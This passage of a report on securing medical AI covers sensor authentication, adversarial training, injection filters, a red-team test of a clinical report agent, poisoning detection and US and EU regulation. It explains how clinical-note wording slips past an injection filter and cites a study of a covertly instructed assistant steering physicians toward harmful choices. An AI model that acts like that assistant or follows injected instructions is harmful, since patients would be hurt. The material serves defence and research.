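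| Return to an earlier model | Recover | — | — | — | Argued |

### Authenticated device data

A glucose sensor and an app can share a secret key. For each reading, the sensor uses the key to calculate a short code from the value and a counter, then sends the value, counter and code to the app. The app repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. A neighbour who changes 110 to 210 on the Bluetooth link can't produce the matching code without the key. If she records a genuine 210 after lunch and resends it at midnight, the app rejects it because the counter is out of date.

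This would stop the attack that Elnawawy and colleagues assumed in their glucose experiment. It fails if the sensor itself receives a false signal, because the sensor then attaches a valid code to a false value. It also fails against altered firmware, which can use the key, against malicious software that changes the value after the phone has checked it, and in the case of the bus driver's brother, who would pass every check.

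An attacker can still jam the link. The app then has no readings, which is usually safer than having false ones, provided it doesn't keep dosing from the last value it received.

The sensor's maker and the app's maker both have to support the authentication scheme. An app that refuses unauthenticated readings would shut out patients with older monitors, some of whom may be unable to afford a new one.

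### Plausibility checks and a second sensor

A plausibility check compares a reading with what the patient's body could do. Suppose a glucose app rejects any change of more than 20 mg/dL in five minutes. It would block a jump from 110 to 210, but an attacker who adds 15 at each reading would pass 210 in 35 minutes. The rule slows the attacker but doesn't limit the total change. A better check also considers meals and insulin, since a steady rise with no food and plenty of active insulin is suspicious. But patients forget to record snacks, so this check will also flag some accurate readings.

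A second sensor can limit the error. Suppose the app gives correction insulin only when two sensors agree within 30 mg/dL, and an attacker controls one of them. If the other is accurate, the attacker can raise the reading by at most 30. Under the simple dosing rule described earlier, the patient ends up below her target by the size of the error, so with a target of 110 she falls to 80 instead of 10. If the unaffected sensor reads 15 too high, she falls to 65, which is low but much less dangerous than 10.

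The two sensors must not share a weakness. Two monitors of the same model have the same Bluetooth flaw, and a transmitter near the patient may disturb both. A finger-prick test is more independent but impractical every five minutes, so an app could request one only before a large correction. When the two sensors disagree, the app can't tell which to trust, so it needs a response that is safe whichever one is wrong.

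### Three false alarms a day

A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine readings, it raises an average of 2.88 false alarms per patient per day, or 576 a day for a clinic monitoring 200 patients. If the errors were independent, a patient would have only a 5.5% chance of a day without a false alarm (0.99²⁸⁸).

Genuine attacks would be lost among these alarms. Suppose an attacker targets one of 10,000 patients on a given day, which is probably a large overestimate. The detector raises 28,800 false alarms that day, so even if it also flags all 288 of the victim's readings, only about 1% of the alarms are genuine.

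To cut false alarms to one per patient per month, the detector could wrongly flag only about one reading in 8,600. It could instead sound an alarm only after three suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a million readings, or one false alarm per patient every nine and a half years. But errors cluster, because a patient may lie on her sensor for an hour. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur at 0.25% of readings, or about five times a week. Waiting for three readings also gives an attacker 10 to 15 minutes before anyone responds.

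The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. A request for a finger-prick test is a nuisance, so a few a week may be tolerable. Stopping insulin automatically can cause harm if the readings were true, so a detector that does this needs to be wrong much less often. The app could first request the test and pause large corrections until the patient answers.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training first alters each training image to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered version. The developer looks for the θ that

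minimises the average of max L(f(x + d; θ), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e,

where the maximum is over all permitted changes d. In practice the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent. Ten attack steps per image mean roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

In *SafeMed-R1*, described earlier, adversarially trained models held up much better under attack, which is why a maker might use adversarial training. The protection is reliable only for the kinds of change used in training. A model trained against faint noise may still fail when someone rotates the picture or pastes a bright patch over it. It would probably also classify a convincing forged tumour as a real one.

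The method often reduces accuracy on unaltered images. If accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, 200 more patients in every 10,000 would get a wrong result. That would be a bad trade for a rural clinic where a radiologist looks at every image. It makes more sense for an insurer that pays claims automatically, because the people sending the images have a reason to cheat.

### Filters and reminders for chatbots

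A filter examines text before the model reads it. The one in *Why Trust Your Agent?* converts a request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords,

up to a maximum of 1. Similarity compares the request with 55 known injection phrases, anomaly measures how far it is from ordinary requests, and keywords adds points for suspicious words. The filter rejects a request that scores 0.70 or more and logs one that scores at least 0.40.

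An instruction written as a clinical note can score low on all three measures. With a similarity of 0.35, an anomaly score of 0.30 and no suspicious words, the risk is about 0.33, so the filter passes the note without logging it. The filter rejected only 2 of the 20 attacks placed in patients' records, both generic orders to override the rules. It missed both attacks that split up the suspicious words. It rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy tests, but those tests only repeated two types of report.

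Searching text for commands cannot detect false information that contains no commands. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a test of 20 language models. The test included real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation. The models accepted false information in almost 47% of cases when it came in a hospital note, compared with 9% when it came from Reddit.

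An operator can instead add a safety reminder to the model's instructions. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 openly available models. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, quotes the reminder as "verify or escalate if unsafe". Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes another experiment, in which GPT models complied with every request to write misinformation based on a false premise, such as telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is the same drug. The models rejected 94% of the requests and gave the correct reason when researchers invited them to refuse and had them recall the relevant facts first.

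Reminders are easy to add and worth including. But the model receives both the reminder and the attacker's message as text, so it may follow the attacker's message if that is more persuasive.

### Separating untrusted text from an agent's permissions

A stronger approach limits what the model can do if hidden instructions mislead it. CaMeL, a general design described in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, plans an agent's steps from the user's request alone, before outside text can influence them. If a nurse asks for a summary of a referral letter, the plan is to open the letter, summarise it and show her the result. Hidden text in the letter can't add an order for medicine, because the steps are already set. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the rules don't allow. It solved most tasks in a general test of agents, but made the agents somewhat less useful.

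The summary may still be false. If the letter gives the wrong dose, the nurse sees that dose even though the agent has stayed within its permissions.

### A defended medical agent, before and after

Liam Kearns tested this distinction in May and June 2026, using an application that writes reports on hospital visits, including Covid-19 cases. All the patient records were synthetic. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the user's device held the data for the prompt, so the user could alter it.

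Kearns considered three attackers. The first was a logged-in user who changed the data on its way to the server. The second could write in a patient's free-text fields, for instance through a stolen staff account. The third could alter a reference collection of X-rays that the agent searched. None had access to the models' parameters or the server. Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each attacker and ran them once on five small commercial models.

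The new design builds prompts on the server and divides the work among four agents. Each agent gets only the data and tools it needs, and ordinary software blocks any tool call that isn't on that agent's list. The filter described above checks the initial request, and a further check looks for unauthorised tool calls before passing on an agent's output.

Attacks through the reference X-rays succeeded 31% of the time before the redesign and 10% after. The success rate for attacks through free-text fields fell from 42% to 25%. Attacks that changed data on the user's device had succeeded 59% of the time, but Kearns didn't repeat them because the new design never reads the prompt from the device. The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

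| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through reference X-rays | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The redesign largely stopped attacks that required the agent to do something outside its job, and no attack on the redesigned agent revealed a patient's record. It did little to stop false diagnoses in the free-text fields, because the agent is supposed to use what clinicians write there. Two attacks posing as physicians' notes succeeded against all five models in both designs. The remaining attacks are also the more dangerous ones, because a false Covid-19 result would harm a patient more than a leaked list of tools.

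Without attacks, the redesign raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, but it also made reports slower and, in most cases, more expensive. The median report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, and its cost rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models. For the smallest model, the cost of a Covid-19 report rose by 51%. The agents also lost their memory of earlier requests, which would matter more in a product that follows a patient over several consultations.

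The original design was weak, so the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that security has no drawbacks. A single agent with better protection might have done as well, but Kearns didn't test one. The filter and the tool list can each account for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that stopped working, and the experiment can't show which controls stopped the other 31. Kearns wrote the attacks, built the defence and scored the results alone, and he grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results.

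Kearns proposes preventing false diagnoses by having ordinary software insert the clinical values after the model has written the report. If a separate image classifier gives a 90% probability of Covid-19, injected text then can't change that number. Software would also compare the model's written conclusion with the classifier's result and flag any conflict. Kearns hasn't evaluated this defence. It seems well suited to values from a trusted tool, but much of a medical report, such as the patient's account of her pain, can't be checked against an independent source.

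### Disagreement among several models

An independent comparison could also help detect poisoned training data. Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), which runs different models on the same case and has people investigate where the models disagree. For a pneumonia detector, the comparison would include the current version, the two before it and products from other vendors. If only the current version misses pneumonia in one group of patients, radiologists would look for the cause.

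The method needs at least one model that the attacker hasn't reached. An insider who has added false images for two years may have poisoned all three versions. Products from different vendors may also share a foundation model, so they could all give the same wrong answer.

Models also disagree because of ordinary errors, which can make an attack hard to notice. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, two models disagree on 4% of them, and five contain a backdoor's trigger. Radiologists reviewing the 400 disagreements may correct all five missed cancers and still see nothing unusual, because the other 395 cases also contain mistakes. A backdoor that affects a whole group of patients would be easier to notice. If the models disagreed on 12% of that group's X-rays, the hospital could spot the pattern without recognising any single case as an attack.

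The paper describes every configuration of MEDLEY as a theoretical proposal and lists each as "unvalidated". The team hasn't assessed MEDLEY's computing costs or whether clinics could run it. Hospitals would also have to pay for several models and perhaps send images to several companies. Comparing a new version of a model with the previous one on a fixed set of cases is cheaper, and a maker has reason to do it anyway to catch ordinary mistakes.

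### Fixed dose limits outside the model

A pump can refuse to deliver more than a set amount of insulin, whatever the model recommends. If the limit is c units and one unit lowers the patient's glucose by S, correction insulin can lower it by at most c × S. With a limit of 1 unit in any three hours and a fall of 50 mg/dL per unit, a patient at 110 mg/dL would drop to about 60 mg/dL. She would need sugar but would be in much less danger than after an unlimited overdose.

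The limit has to cap the total dose over a time window, because a limit of 1 unit per dose, with a new dose possible every five minutes, would allow 12 units an hour. It also has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. If the cloud server stores both the model and the limit, an intruder there can raise the limit before sending an overdose.

A dose limit works the same way whether an excessive dose results from a false reading, a poisoned model, an injected instruction or an ordinary error, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But a strict limit delays treatment for people who need more. A patient whose true level is 310 needs 4 units to return to 110, and under this limit the fourth would arrive nine hours after the first. The pump could allow a larger dose after a finger-prick test confirms the high reading. An upper limit also doesn't protect a patient whose pump delivers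 too little.

Chatbots can have similar limits. For example, Doctronic does not prescribe controlled substances, which is such a limit if software outside the model enforces it. Fixed rules are much harder to write for general advice, such as whether a headache can wait until morning.

### Returning to an earlier model

A company that discovers a backdoor in version 8 of its model can go back to version 7 if it has a saved copy, a signature to verify that the file is unaltered, and the older software needed to run it. It also has to know that version 7 is clean. Abtahi and colleagues expect some poisoning to go unnoticed for more than a year, and by then the company may have released several affected versions.

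The false records are still in the training data after the rollback. Unless the company removes them, version 9 may learn the same backdoor. The older model may also have faults that version 8 corrected, so the company should test it before restoring it everywhere.

A rollback protects future patients but doesn't correct the results others have already received. The clinic has to find everyone whose images were read by version 8 and decide which images to read again, so it should record the model version with each result. It also needs a way to care for people while the model is offline. For someone with diabetes, that could be a finger-prick meter and a written plan for calculating doses by hand.

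### Will a clinician catch it?

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes clinicians as the last line of defence against algorithmic mistakes. They can protect a patient from an attack only if several conditions are met.

1. A clinician sees the output before it takes effect.
2. She has information that the attacker hasn't altered.
3. She recognises that the output is wrong.
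4. She has the time and authority to overrule it.

Human review usually doesn't protect patient-facing chatbots and automatic pumps, because nobody checks each answer or dose. A remote clinician may also have little independent information, so review works much better against invisible changes to images than against false readings that look normal.

The most striking evidence on whether clinicians recognise bad advice appeared in October 2026. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reported on an experiment with 225 physicians. The primary study, a medRxiv preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, found that covert steering raised harmful choices from 2% to 49%, as noted earlier. The preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, according to *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes).

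In the randomised experiment, which covered 2,485 targeted decision points, physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines all judged neurocritical care cases. The same model worked under two sets of secret instructions. One kept it in line with expert consensus, and the other told it to steer the physicians towards harmful options.

With the hostile assistant, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when the assistant was aligned. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and more experienced physicians weren't clearly better protected.

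These figures compare a hostile assistant with a helpful one, so part of the fall in correct decisions may come from losing good advice. The cases were simulated, so no patient could deteriorate and prompt a second look. Some of the physicians may also have been working outside their own specialty. A 49% rate of harmful choices is still worrying, but the rate in a real clinic could be quite different.

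Other experiments found that bad advice influences physicians. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes one in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictional cases. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug, regardless of how reliable they thought AI was.

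There is also good evidence that reviewers catch errors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians received imperfect AI advice on six difficult decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the advice. Less prescriptive advice led to worse decisions (42.9%), so giving physicians more room to reason for themselves isn't automatically safer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did.

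The sepsis and steering results are compatible. In the sepsis case, physicians were judging problems in their own field, and the advice was weak because the model performed poorly in complex cases. The hostile assistant steered users toward a goal and could argue for it in conversation. A reviewer who is good at catching a model's mistakes may therefore be much worse at catching deliberate manipulation.

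Some manipulation also leaves advice that looks reasonable. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that adding drug advertisements raised the rate at which models chose the advertised drug from 35.0% to 47.6%. The advertisements didn't clearly increase choices of an inferior drug, so a clinician reviewing one answer might have nothing to correct. Someone would have to compare many answers to detect the influence.

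Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to how well they check AI output. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said that they, not the AI, made the decisions, yet three described a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Time also limits checking. Christopher Myers, a business professor, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that deciding when to override AI places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

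Clinicians may be more likely to catch a model's mistake if they record their own judgement before seeing its answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests this as a hypothesis to test. The extra step takes time, which offsets some of the benefit of using AI, so a clinic might reserve it for high-risk decisions. For false device readings, a new measurement would help more than a second opinion on the same number.

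### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail as soon as someone designs an attack to get around it. In the poisoned fine-tuning experiment described earlier, rewording users' questions lost most of its effect once the attacker anticipated it. A developer who tested only the original attack would have greatly overestimated the protection.

Kearns didn't test attacks adapted to his finished design. Two of the 20 free-text attacks failed because they resembled the filter's known phrases, and an attacker who knew how the filter worked would use different wording. She might learn this from published code, a former employee or repeated attempts on her own account. The fall from 42% to 25% is therefore best read as the result against attackers who don't adapt.

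Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Authenticated readings can remain secure under that assumption, because knowing how the app calculates the authentication code doesn't reveal the key, and the maker can replace a stolen key. A dose limit also holds up well, because an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it but can't cause a larger overdose. Filters and anomaly detectors are weaker in this respect, because an attacker who knows the threshold can work out how to pass.

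In a useful test, a skilled team knows the design of the defence and can attack it repeatedly, and the testers report how many attempts the team needed. They should also measure how many legitimate requests the defence blocks, because otherwise a filter that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Pan and Gong (2025) argue for replacing static checklists with tests that keep changing. Their tests extracted private information in 86% of scenarios, and changed clinical recommendations in 81% of fairness tests by introducing cognitive biases.

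Such testing takes expertise that many clinics don't have. The Regulatory Review notes that smaller and underfunded hospitals often lack the staff even to check how an AI system performs locally. Makers are better placed to do adversarial testing, and they need to repeat it when they change the model, its instructions or its tools. A clinic can still test its own procedures, for example by checking whether a nurse who receives a suspicious reading knows whom to call and how to stop the pump.

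## What regulators require of makers and care providers

A maker's legal duty to secure a product against attackers depends mostly on whether it is a medical device. Many health chatbots are not, so their makers can legally skip security tests that the maker of a glucose app would have to justify omitting.

### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded several functions, including clinic administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and storing or displaying test results without interpreting them. It has also excluded some software that gives health professionals recommendations whose basis they can check for themselves. That exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses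 a similar test, based on the medical purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising.

Both tests depend on what the maker intends, not on what the model can do. A company that sells a chatbot for general use has not made a device just because a patient pastes in her blood results. If another company puts the same model in an app and advertises the app as detecting kidney disease, the app is probably a device, although the model is equally vulnerable to prompt injection in both products.

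| Chatbot | Probably not a device if it | Probably a device if it |
|---|---|---|
| Explains test results | Describes what a test measures and the normal range | Tells a patient which disease her results suggest |
| Renews prescriptions | Passes the request to a doctor, who decides | Judges whether the patient should stay on the medicine |
| Sets insulin doses | Only reminds her of a dose her doctor chose | Calculates a dose from her readings |

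The first chatbot is the hardest to classify, because a patient who asks about a high creatinine level usually wants to know whether her kidneys are failing. Its classification may also change soon. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a new draft of the agency's policy on device software, which covers the low-risk functions it chooses not to regulate, and FDA is still taking comments on generative AI.

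A state can permit software to renew prescriptions, as Utah has in Doctronic's pilot, but this doesn't settle whether the software is a device under federal law. A maker could argue that its product only applies a protocol that doctors wrote. That argument is weaker if the chatbot asks about side effects and uses the answers to decide whether to renew, because it is then making a treatment decision.

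Regulatory requirements apply most clearly to the insulin chatbot. The FDA has already authorised d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system that can run on an ordinary phone, according to Mitra and colleagues. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death.

One app can contain both a device function, such as a dose calculator, and a non-device function, such as a chat window for recipes. FDA warns that someone could hack a non-device function to make it perform a device function and harm patients. A maker must therefore include the chat window in its security assessment, even though recipes aren't medical.

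### Section 524B

The main US law on device security is section 524B of the same Act, which applies to applications for marketing authorisation submitted since March 29, 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. A Bluetooth radio is enough, so a glucose sensor that communicates only with a phone is covered. A USB port that only a repair technician uses is also enough.

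The maker of a cyber device must do the following.

- Submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.
- Release updates on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
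- Provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

The list of components would help a maker find out quickly whether its product contains one of the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases. It is less useful against poisoning, because the law requires makers to list software components but doesn't mention training data. A model with a backdoor could therefore come with a complete list.

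Section 524B doesn't cover every device in use. A device cleared before March 2023 is covered only when its maker has to submit a modified version, and some low-risk devices never need a submission. If the maker of a covered device fails to maintain the required security processes or release the required updates, it commits a prohibited act under federal law.

### What FDA recommends

FDA issued its current premarket cybersecurity guidance on February 3, 2026, the day after new quality-management rules for devices took effect. The rules legally require risk management and software validation. The guidance is not binding and uses "should" to mark recommendations.

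The FDA recommends that makers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and resend messages. Makers should assess how easily someone could exploit each flaw, rather than estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents. The scarcity of recorded attacks on medical AI is therefore not a good reason to leave a flaw in place. Makers should also explain how they would handle an attack that could harm many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward.

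The recommended tests include malformed and unexpected inputs, combinations of vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The maker should report who did the testing and how independent they were of the designers. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year.

Ignoring a recommendation can still have serious consequences for a maker. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The agency could ask for more data and would probably refuse to clear the product if the reply was inadequate. The maker can use a method other than the recommended one, but it has to convince FDA that the method works.

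In January 2025, FDA published separate draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers what makers should submit for devices with at least one AI function and how they should design, deploy and maintain them. Mitra and colleagues report that it names data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion (adversarial examples), data leakage, overfitting, model bias, and performance drift caused by adversaries. Prompt injection isn't in their list, perhaps because existing AI devices are mostly classifiers and forecasters.

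MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the draft was not final, but that the head of FDA's device centre said the agency still planned to finish it. FDA had put it on the B-list, which is for guidance it will publish if resources permit, for the fiscal year that ended in September. The draft is easy to confuse with FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has been final since August 2025 and explains how a maker can get approval in advance for planned changes to an AI model.

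### HIPAA and the delayed revision

The HIPAA Security Rule requires clinics, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. A clinic must therefore guard against intruders changing the glucose readings on its server. But HIPAA usually doesn't apply when a patient types her symptoms into a consumer chatbot, because no clinic or insurer is involved.

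In 2025, the US health department proposed stricter HIPAA security rules that would require vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests at least once a year. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare has increased pressure for reform, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). However, the department has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the department also reclassified the revision from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and that the new date is only a projection.

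Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime. Clinics still need reasonable and appropriate safeguards, but they have more freedom to choose them than the revision would allow.

### The European rules and which date applies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security. They must also specify the security measures needed to run the software, such as protection against unauthorised access. If a device is meant to work with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe. None of these duties mentions adversarial examples or poisoned training data.

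Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but the general duty should cover it, because an outsider who uses hidden text to change a chatbot's output is exploiting a vulnerability.

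These duties don't yet apply. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, and the new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Why the system is high-risk | Date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The Act lists its use as high-risk | December 2, 2027 | Emergency patient triage by software that isn't a medical device |
| It is, or is a safety component of, a product under listed EU safety laws, and needs an outside assessment | August 2, 2028 | An insulin-dosing app |

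The date for medical devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, is therefore August 2, 2028. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this approval, but devices in the lowest risk class usually don't. A triage product that is also a medical device could fall into both rows, so its maker would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

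A system on sale before these duties take effect for it comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an app launched in early 2028 could remain outside Article 15 for years. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. If legislators adopt that change, the 2028 date will matter much less.

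The Act also requires clinics that use high-risk systems to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a clinic controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative for the system's purpose.

### Do regulators ignore adversarial robustness?

In their prompt-injection study, Lee and colleagues wrote that FDA and European regulations "lack adversarial-robustness requirements or mandatory red-team evaluation". The accuracy of this claim depends on the distinction between binding duties, recommendations and required tests. A maker must by law meet a binding duty, but it can replace a recommended method with another that works. A required test is one kind of binding duty, but a law can also require security without specifying a test.

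| Text | Force | Protection against attacks | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Reasonable assurance of security | None specified |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Threat modelling and security controls | None, though it recommends penetration and misuse tests |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft recommendation as of April 2026 | Names poisoning and evasion, among others | None, since it is not binding |
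| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Safeguards for patient data | No specified attack test; the proposed revision would add annual penetration tests |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Information security and safe combinations | Software verification and validation, but no specified attack test |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | Resistance to poisoning and adversarial examples, among others | Testing for compliance, with the method left open |

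For Europe, the first half of the claim is wrong about the law but right about current practice. The EU adopted Article 15 well before the study appeared in December 2025, but no medical device maker has to comply with it yet. Another article of the Act requires makers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. It doesn't name red-teaming, but it is hard to see how a maker could show resistance to attackers without trying to attack the system.

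Europe also has one mandatory adversarial test, which the claim omits. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies to run adversarial tests on their most capable general-purpose models if these pose a "systemic risk". The flagship models that Lee and colleagues attacked may well qualify. But the tests concern large-scale risks to society, so a company could comply without trying to make its model recommend thalidomide.

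The claim is closer to the truth for the United States, where no FDA rule sets a minimum level of adversarial robustness for models and red-teaming is not mandatory. But it goes too far in suggesting that regulators consider only normal operating conditions, since section 524B addresses attacks and FDA asks makers in its guidance to plan for a hostile network. Still, a penetration test may reveal a Bluetooth flaw without testing whether a faint pattern in an image makes the model classify a melanoma as benign. FDA recommends testing against the threats in the maker's own threat model, so a maker that leaves out adversarial examples may never test for them.

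The larger gap is that section 524B covers only devices. Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose commercial models, and a company that offers such a model without a medical purpose has no duties under that section. A stricter robustness test for devices would not apply to its chatbot. To cover the products in the study, regulators would have to extend the definition of a device or regulate health advice from general chatbots in some other way.

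### Security assessments in FDA's public documents

Elnawawy and colleagues looked for security assessments in makers' submissions to FDA, which the agency publishes in summary form. Their table of 20 AI-enabled devices lists "None" for 11, including the One Drop home glucose monitor.

In the other nine entries, four makers, including those of d-Nav and Oxehealth Vital Signs, cited FDA's cybersecurity guidance. The maker of the Iris retinal imaging system cited compliance with HIPAA, which helps protect patients' images but doesn't show that the system can withstand manipulated ones. The maker of IDx-DR considered malware, denial of service, and the confidentiality and integrity of data, but according to the researchers, it didn't assess the camera that supplies the images.

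The paper also reports that more than 80% of makers gave no information or used inadequate methods, 5% used proprietary methods and 12% used existing techniques. These percentages must come from a larger group than the 20 devices, since 12% of 20 is 2.4, which is not a whole number. In the same researchers' later count, mentioned earlier, the figure comparable to the 80% was over 65%, with data to April 2025. Mitra and colleagues found no mention of a security assessment in any summary before 2014, and more mentions in recent ones.

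The fall suggests that makers have become more aware of security, or at least more willing to mention it. But both counts include devices that long predate section 524B, so they are weak evidence of how makers behave under the current law. A count limited to devices submitted since March 2023 would be more useful.

The published summaries are also much shorter than the full submissions, which are mostly confidential. Elnawawy and colleagues write that many makers, such as the maker of the NuVasive Pulse surgical system, do not perform any security evaluation. Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that many makers didn't publicly describe one. Clinics still can't compare the security of two products if neither maker publishes its assessment.

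Their criticism that FDA's guidance focused on communication between devices and IT networks is now out of date, because they were citing the 2014 version. The current guidance also covers devices that aren't networked and asks makers to assess the whole system, including other companies' equipment. Their point about peripheral devices seems to have been sound, since FDA now recommends much of what they wanted.

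### When another company's sensor sends false data

Suppose the glucose monitor and the dosing app in the earlier Bluetooth example come from different companies. An attacker exploits a flaw in the monitor to change a reading from 110 mg/dL to 210. The app's model meets every requirement that applies to it and correctly calculates a dose for the false value.

The monitor's maker is responsible to FDA for the flaw. If section 524B covers the monitor, the maker must have a plan for handling such vulnerabilities and must release an update. The app's maker can't update another company's monitor, and FDA's examples of the "related systems" that a maker must keep secure are systems that the maker controls.

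The app's maker still has duties of its own, because FDA holds makers responsible for identifying and controlling the risks in the systems where they expect their devices to operate. FDA recommends that they consider extra protection in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth Low Energy. If the app accepted any reading from any monitor, its maker would therefore have trouble arguing that the false 210 was entirely someone else's fault. The maker would have a better defence if the app had required authenticated readings and the attacker had stolen the monitor's key.

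A maker can transfer some risk to users, for instance by telling them to install updates, but FDA recommends doing so only if users know about the risk and can manage it. Makers should consider including such tasks in usability tests. A warning about insecure Bluetooth pairing deep in a manual would do little to protect a patient who has never changed her phone's settings.

The FDA has made the division of work clearer for automated insulin delivery. Mitra and colleagues describe a framework with separate categories for pumps, glucose monitors and the software that controls dosing, all of which must communicate reliably and securely. The Twiist system, approved in April 2025, combines a Deka pump, the Tidepool Loop algorithm and a FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus monitor. Current systems don't use machine learning, but the same division of work could suit systems that do. It is harder to apply to an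 app that accepts readings from dozens of older meters.

These rules set each company's duties to the regulator, but courts decide who compensates the patient. In the United States, that decision can depend on the state and the type of approval the device received. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

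If both the monitor and the app were defective and contributed to the overdose, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can then argue about their shares. A company cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the attacker who exploited the defect. But if the app was not defective, its maker owes her nothing under the directive, and she must claim from the monitor's maker. The clinic may also be liable under ordinary negligence law, for example if it supplied the monitor and ignored a security update.
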